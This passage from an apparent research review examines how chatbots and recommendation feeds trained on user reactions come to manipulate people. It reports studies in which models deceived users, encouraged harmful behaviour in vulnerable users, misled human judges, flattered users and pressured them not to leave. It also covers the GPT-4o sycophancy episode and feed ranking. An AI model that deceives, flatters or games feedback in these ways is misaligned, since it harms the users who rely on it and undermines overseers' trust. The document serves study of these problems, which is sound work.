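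In the therapy setting, the team then changed the users so that only 2% still rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. This is the outcome expected from the invented example of the 2%, provided the system could tell the two groups apart. The researchers made that easy by including hints in the background descriptions that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They report that the model still identified the vulnerable users when the hints about gullibility were removed, so it could use other differences between the groups. A real company's users would not come with descriptions, but many would describe themselves over a long conversation.

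A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to vulnerable users, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. They caution that this written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

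They also tried two safeguards. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini judge every conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the judge worked well in all four settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that got through. In the booking setting, the judge stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit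 New York in such bad weather. Travellers may never suspect that such a question is a way to avoid admitting a failure, whereas they will soon find out if a ticket doesn't exist.

### Whether real users reward the same things

That experiment used only simulated users. The researchers wrote users who rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave that way to earn the reward. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that only a small minority of real users would need to behave like the simulated ones, since the model learned to target a group of just 2%. That is a fair answer to the objection that most people are more sensible, but it doesn't settle whether real users reward bad behaviour consistently enough for training to detect it among millions of other ratings. The formal models also predict more manipulation from systems that plan further ahead, but when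 the team tried to reward results over as many as ten steps, training was too unstable to test this.

Some ratings from real users are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, in ways they would later regret, got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Such conversations were a small share of the total, and nobody trained a model on these ratings to see what it would learn.

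*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart reactions that users attach to about one in 1,000 replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, but one gave no weight to hearts, one gave them some weight and one gave them a lot. Meta then randomly assigned real users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

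The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the version with none, and the middle version received 10% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 16% for the first and 4% for the second, and safety scores also slipped. The replies became more cheerful and asked half as many follow-up questions. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7% of replies with no reward for hearts and 2.8% with the strongest, and sometimes the chatbot repeated its farewell turn after turn. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so the reward model had learned to associate hearts with farewells.

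This is feedback gaming on a live product, although it exploited users' habit of clicking rather than an error of judgement. Han and colleagues did not measure whether it left users worse off. Two other findings are more worrying than the farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be most emotionally involved. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and tended to give justified refusals lower scores, so accuracy and safety depended on the other rewards.

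### Convincing raters without being right

Paid raters can also reward wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote computer programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming tasks, the models were rewarded when their programs passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged whether the models' outputs were correct. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for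 correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 pp | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 pp | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 pp | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

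The models became hardly any more accurate, and in the worst case the judges' accuracy fell below chance. The judges still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they were not making less effort. The trained model invented more convincing statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and no longer contradicted itself within an argument. Its programs became harder to read and passed the tests that judges wrote. Trusting a consistent, well-supported argument is a sensible shortcut for someone with three minutes to check a long passage, but training had selected arguments for appearing consistent and well supported.

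The paper's account of how this came about has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that nearly nine in ten lacked the information needed to answer the question. They also found that the reward models were never given the passages. A model trained under those conditions can earn approval only by sounding right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

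They then retrained a model on the questions, giving both it and the reward model the whole passage. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result seems fragile. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. The original team told them that it had withheld the information deliberately, because human raters often lack information too, though it had not explained this in the paper.

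Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled the judges much less often when they were wrong. This result and the critique together suggest that the quality of the reward matters more than preference training itself. The verdicts of the 45 judges are still good evidence that people can approve wrong answers at a high rate, but weak evidence that ordinary preference training with paid raters produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in commercial products. The best-known case is the 2025 GPT-4o update.

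A chatbot can also become misleading when it has the facts. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products whose specifications only it could see. Another language model rated the advice, either straight after the conversation or after learning how the purchase had turned out. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to shoppers fell until they were worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a shopper asked for a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the options had it when none did.

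Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of chatbot in an imaginary shop. Right after the conversation, both groups were about equally satisfied (3.74 out of 5 with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 with the other). Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the first group but was almost unchanged in the second, at 3.71. In the first group, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% in the second.

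This is unusually direct evidence of harm by people's own standards, because each product could be checked against the shopper's stated requirement. The harm came from deception, which doesn't require a reasoning error. The flaw was asking shoppers to rate the advice before they could know whether it was good. Delaying the rating removes the reward for raising false hopes. The delay can be simulated, as Liang and colleagues did by having a language model predict the outcomes during training. The method would be harder to apply when results take years to appear or people disagree about what counts as a good result. The purchases were also imaginary, and the chatbots' replies to the 200 people were written in advance.

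### Competing for customers, voters and attention

Companies and campaigns are likely to train models on results such as sales or votes as well as ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each pair of messages, 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version also on what the audience had thought of each message. They still instructed the models to be truthful. The table shows, for the version that included the audience's thoughts, how many messages a language model judged to misrepresent the product or contain disinformation.

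| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | False messages before training | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, rising from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

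The paper's headline figures make the harms look more dramatic by presenting them as relative increases. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, for instance, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but in both pairs the gain and the harm come from different training runs. The overall direction is fairly consistent, though Llama's posts on social media became more accurate as they became more popular.

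El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which confirms that success with a simulated audience can carry over to a real one. Misleading pitches became only about 0.3 percentage points more common after training, far too small an increase to explain a lead of 6 points over an even split. Deception therefore looks more like a by-product of learning to sell than the reason for the success. It can still harm customers, and a company that tracked only sales would have no reason to look for it.

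### Where flattery comes from

Sycophancy is probably the most familiar behaviour that developers did not ask for, and researchers have usually blamed preference training. That explanation owes much to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which scored pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features and identified which features predicted the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, but they also preferred truthful answers, so the same ratings encouraged both flattery and honesty.

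Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* with a stricter definition of sycophancy, which excludes agreeing with a user who is right. They had a language model assess the user's claim as well as the reply. In Anthropic's ratings, the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap was similar among users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, but almost vanished in a dataset from raters in five countries.

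The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The largest exception was on Chatbot Arena, where users who made a mistaken claim about morality or relationships favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in the five-country dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. The preference seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge.

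Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that marks replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values that might lead such a judge to favour flattery, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained one small model on criteria that emphasised these values and another on criteria that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher in the first. A developer could easily choose these values with good intentions. Putting a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect without any training, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

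Sycophancy can also appear before preference training begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests of sycophancy on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The fine-tuned copies that had not yet had preference training were already at least 92% as sycophantic as the copies that had.

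In one of the tests, users described their background and opinions before asking a question, and a neutral model would side with them half the time. All three models sided with them about 72% of the time after pre-training, 80% to 92% after fine-tuning, and 92% to 94% at the end of training. For one of them, the largest increase came in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and didn't use human preferences. Fine-tuning doesn't increase every kind of sycophancy, though. On a different test, which measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, fine-tuned models did so less often than copies that had only been pre-trained.

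These results weaken the claim that human raters are the main cause, but they don't rule out the raters' influence. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training and could have passed on its effects. The results are also consistent with Shapira and colleagues' mathematical analysis, which implies that preference training can only strengthen agreement that the model already shows. Earlier training stages may produce the tendency to agree, and ratings may then increase it or, as in most of Yang and colleagues' comparisons, leave it roughly unchanged.

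### Three sources of uninstructed manipulation

A model may manipulate people without being told to because training rewarded manipulation, because it copied the behavior from human text, or because it chose manipulation as a way to complete a task. The experiments give ways to tell these explanations apart.

Training a model on a reward can create or increase manipulation. The simulated therapist and the shopping chatbot are the clearest cases, because the researchers compared models before and after training, or under different rewards. The natural remedy is a better reward, and delayed ratings worked well in the shopping experiment.

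Models copy some forms of manipulation from their training text, such as sales techniques from the internet, before anyone rewards them for it. Changing the ratings would leave the habit in place, so Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the training text and example replies more carefully.

A model can start using manipulation when its goal changes, without any change in its training. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the same model used manipulative tactics far more often once it had a hidden goal, even without instructions to manipulate. In its August 2026 *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents working on a technical task had tried to deceive real people, during tests for which it had switched off some of the models' safety filters. Better ratings and cleaner training text may make such behaviour rarer, but deception can still help with a task that doesn't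 involve pleasing anyone. Developers therefore also need to limit what an agent can do and monitor what it does.

Imitation and reward can also combine. A company that never collects user ratings might fine-tune its model on replies from another company's chatbot, which learned to flatter from ratings. The first company's records would then show only imitation, although the flattery began with a reward.

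## What recommendation algorithms do to users' choices

Social media companies were training software on people's reactions long before anyone trained a chatbot that way. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and viewing time in 2012, and that Instagram and Twitter began ranking their feeds in 2016. Recommender systems now choose what billions of people see. They are the largest available test of whether a system rewarded for reactions learns to exploit people's reasoning errors, and the evidence comes from real users.

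### From predicted reactions to a ranked feed

When someone opens a social media app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the person is to like each post, reply to it, share it or linger over it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

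In 2023, Twitter published the weights its recommendation algorithm gave to users' reactions. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of retweeting it and a 0.2% chance of replying. On those three reactions, the photo scores 0.087. An insulting political post with a 2% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 2% of a reply scores 0.29. The political post ranks higher, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo, because angry replies count as much as friendly ones.

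Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Platforms rank clickbait and spam lower, and five of the seven at the workshop also predicted how users would answer survey questions about a post. But predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, is still the main factor on most large platforms, and ranking by it keeps people using them. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

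### When more viewing means less satisfaction

More viewing benefits users only if they view what they want to view. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two sides. The considered side wants to see a certain number of posts and then stop. The impulsive side reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if a post appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. This resembles present bias, since the reward of the next post is immediate and the loss of time comes later.

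The model has four quantities. Each post is worth v to the considered side until it has had enough, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, there is a probability q that the considered side wants another. The probability that a post hooks the impulsive side is p, which the researchers call moreishness. Then, for anyone who visits at all:

average posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

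average satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the posts the user wanted, and the second covers the rest. If v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants 10 posts on average, gains 0.5 from each, and loses 1 from every unwanted post.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
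| Higher | 0 | The user stops visiting |

A company that recorded only the length of visits would count the move from 10 posts to 14 as an improvement. It would record the same increase if its posts became good enough for the user to want 14 of them, but then the user's satisfaction would rise to 7. The company cannot distinguish the two cases from the user's behavior during the visit. In the example, the company profits most at the level of moreishness that leaves the user with no benefit.

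Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from treating behaviour as proof of what people want, so better intentions alone would not remove it. They also accept that content that keeps people watching can be more valuable to them, in which case satisfaction and viewing can rise together for a while before they diverge.

They also assume that users know roughly what a visit will be worth and stay away when it isn't worth it. Someone who underestimates their own impulsiveness would keep coming back even when the visits aren't worth it.

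### How much use people would rather avoid

Economists have tested whether real users have this kind of inner conflict. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid some people to cut down on social media and gave some a tool for limiting their own future screen time. People with no self-control problem have little reason to set such limits, since they can stop when they like, yet the limits reduced use substantially. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems. The users Kleinberg and colleagues describe would, if similarly unaware, keep returning even though it left them worse off.

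Participants seemed to benefit. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, a summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, says they reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less on their phones. This is better evidence of harm by people's own standards than most laboratory studies of chatbots provide, because participants were limiting their own phone use in daily life.

The 31% estimate depends on the economic model, however, and in a later brief for Brookings (2026), the three economists apply it only to the people in their experiment. It also doesn't show how much ranking contributes, because the experiment did not compare feeds, and people can spend too long on a chronological feed or a group chat too. The estimate measures a weakness that a ranking system could exploit, but not how far any system has done so.

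### What Twitter users reacted to and what they wanted

The most direct test of ranking compared posts an algorithm selected with posts people said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

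Tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They also expressed more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD). Readers wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones (−0.18 SD), but slightly preferred its selection across all tweets (0.06 SD).

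Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because tweets from the other side had disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The psychologist William Brady and colleagues have argued that feeds exploit biases in how people learn from one another, including a habit of paying attention to emotional and moral messages and to their own group. The audit supports this for anger, because angry posts drew reactions that people didn't endorse when asked. But people still favoured their own political side when they had time to think, so that preference is probably not an exploited impulse, whatever its effect on politics.

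### The case that feeds give people what they want

Many researchers doubt that ranking exploits users much. Users choose whom to follow, and those choices shape most of what they see. Studies found that viewers often reached extremist videos on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected that recommendations led them there step by step. Twitter users' slight overall preference for the algorithm's tweets also fits this view, as does the finding that people on chronological feeds use the platforms less for years afterwards.

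Low use of the alternatives is weaker evidence of what users want. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research that found that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed. They also cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a lawsuit by the state of Massachusetts, about a setting that hides the number of likes on a post. Only 0.72% of users turned the setting on themselves, but 35% kept it on when it was the default. Changing the default on this real product made a difference of 34 percentage points, far more than most nudges achieve, so a company can't infer much from users who leave a setting alone.

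Distinguishing the two readings requires measurements other than time spent, such as users' ratings of randomly chosen posts, which also cover people who never click. But answers change with the wording of the question, and some people may not admit to enjoying a quarrel. One platform found that its predictions of users' survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so even a company that wanted to rank posts by what users want on reflection could only estimate this roughly.

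Another way to test whether engagement reflects what people want is to see whether they keep coming back over months. YouTube once ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some measures of quality from its ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month they were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than the comparison group. If the extra engagement had reflected what people wanted, it should have lasted. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, but an imperfect one, because habit can also bring people back to something they regret.

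The most informative experiment would combine the audit with the self-control study. Researchers would randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and offer everyone the same tool for limiting future use. If ranking increases use by appealing to impulse, people with the ranked feed should set themselves tighter limits relative to how much they use it. If ranking mainly finds better posts, they should use the feed more but feel no greater need to limit their use.

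### Political attitudes barely move, with some exceptions

Changing a feed's algorithm can change what people see without measurably changing their political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, starting before the 2020 US election. On average, these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abuse. The researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge, polarisation or other key attitudes.

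A newer trial suggests why removing an algorithm might do so little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

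The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and people new to it began following such accounts. Those who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, so much of its influence persisted. If something similar happens on Facebook, a three-month break would come too late to show what years of ranking had done. This explanation is uncertain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply have reacted differently.

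Neither trial changed how people felt about the opposing party, but two experiments that targeted hostile or divisive posts did. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down users' X feeds. The experiment involved 1,256 users, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, and lasted little more than a week. It shifted feelings towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

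*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. The rankings promoted constructive posts, reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 points. This is about as much as American polarisation rises on average in two and a half years, but it is only 0.03 standard deviations. The browser extension that applied the rankings worked only on desktop computers.

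People with the alternative rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.04 SD), mainly those who received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. This favours the view that ordinary feeds suit their users fairly well. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so X's ordinary ranking did not maximise time spent.

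These trials show that the order of posts can change attitudes, but not that a reasoning error is responsible. Someone who sees more conservative posts for seven weeks and becomes more conservative may have weighed each post sensibly, like the judge who sees only the evidence that a prosecutor chose to collect.

### What optimisation found and what the companies knew

People at the companies decided to rank posts by engagement and set the weights, but they did not have to specify which posts would get reactions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains that the code Twitter released in 2023 didn't specify how to rank tweets, because models had learned that from records of past engagement. In *X algorithm*, the description that accompanies X's 2026 code, xAI says it has since removed every hand-engineered feature and relies on a model that predicts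 reactions from a user's history.

An engineer could therefore build a feed that favours angry posts without knowing that anger attracts replies. The audit is the best evidence of emergent exploitation outside the laboratory, but it is indirect because it examined what the algorithm selected, not what its designers intended. The conservative tilt on X is harder to classify. The ranking algorithm might have learned it from users' reactions, or it might reflect the company's preference, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out the owner's influence.

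An effect that begins as a by-product of a recommendation algorithm stops being one once the company notices it. In 2018, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". A 2020 analysis inside Facebook found that users judged the most widely seen posts "bad for the world" more often than they did average posts. In 2021, the company, by then aware of the problem, stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares, which showed that it could change the formula.

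Courts have looked mainly at what the companies intended. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (*'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, Common Dreams, 2026). The jury concluded that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and Meta has appealed that finding (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, Associated Press, 2026). In August, in a case brought by US states, a court heard about an internal document that described teenagers as "hooked", according to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026). Meta then agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen protections for children, ending claims by 47 states (*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, PBS News, 2026).

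A settlement doesn't establish the facts, and a jury's verdict on a whole product doesn't show what its ranking model learned. The lawsuits also concern features that people clearly designed. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media* reports that the plaintiffs in a further case blame endless scrolling, among other things. But designed features and learned ranking can strengthen each other. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the effect of autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, depends on what the platform is showing. Autoplay saves a click if the next video is one the viewer wanted, but if ranking has filled the queue with videos that are hard to resist, it removes a moment when the viewer might have stopped.

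## Flattery and emotional pressure in chatbots in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model far too flattering. Like social media platforms, OpenAI had been training its product on users' reactions. This is probably the best-documented case of a chatbot in public use learning to flatter, although most of the documentation comes from OpenAI.

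### The GPT-4o update

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The company later wrote that the new model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

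In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving newer data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

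The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched it.

The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when users' reactions look positive.

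The episode points to emergent exploitation, since nobody set out to produce sycophancy and OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it. It is less clear how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from training the model without that signal. It also did not report whether users made worse decisions during those few days.

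### How flattery affects people who ask for advice

Milder flattery was already common. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers endorsed something the user had done or was planning to do. According to their 2025 preprint, they ran the tests between March and August 2025 and used a version of GPT-4o that was older than the withdrawn update.

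| What the user described | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions about personal matters | 39% | about 87% |
| Disputes in which Reddit users blamed the person asking | 0% | 51% |
| Harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | no comparison | 47% |

The paper's headline finding is that models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. According to a summary by Stanford (2026), where most of the researchers work, this figure combines the first two rows. It must be a difference in percentage points, because nothing can be 49% higher than zero. The 87% in the table also assumes percentage points.

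The human rate for the Reddit disputes was bound to be zero, because the researchers chose disputes in which the top-voted verdict blamed the person asking. The other two rows leave out replies that took no explicit position. A typical model took a position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. Many of the remaining replies simply answered the question, which some users would take as approval.

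Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unacceptable.

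After the live conversations, people who had talked with the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

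People in the live experiment also rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A company that tracked ratings or return visits would conclude that the approving chatbot was the better product.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot, which could have annoyed people or made them more contrite than a balanced adviser would have. It is also hard to tell who was mistaken in the live conversations, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged.

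How people judged the source is a better sign of a reasoning error. Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more influenced by its approval, and participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. They were treating an agreeable source as an impartial one, as the simulated users did in the Bayesian model of sycophantic chatbots. The approving replies were also less likely to discuss the other person's point of view, so people who relied on them saw less of the case against themselves. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect.

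The chatbots in these experiments flattered people because the researchers told them to. The researchers gave the 11 commercial models no such instruction, so those models' flattery is more likely to have emerged without anyone intending it. But a survey of finished models can't show whether the flattery came from imitation, from ratings or from a company's decision to make its product supportive.

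### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance. The companies behind them earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases and advertising, so they have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In three collections of chatbot conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations, and did so more often in longer ones.

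The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times with each of six apps and classified the replies by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish that is owned by a public benefit corporation, never used any.

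The team then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion the team had built, said goodbye, and got either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

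| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something left to say | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
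| Complaining that it is too soon | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claiming to need the user | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

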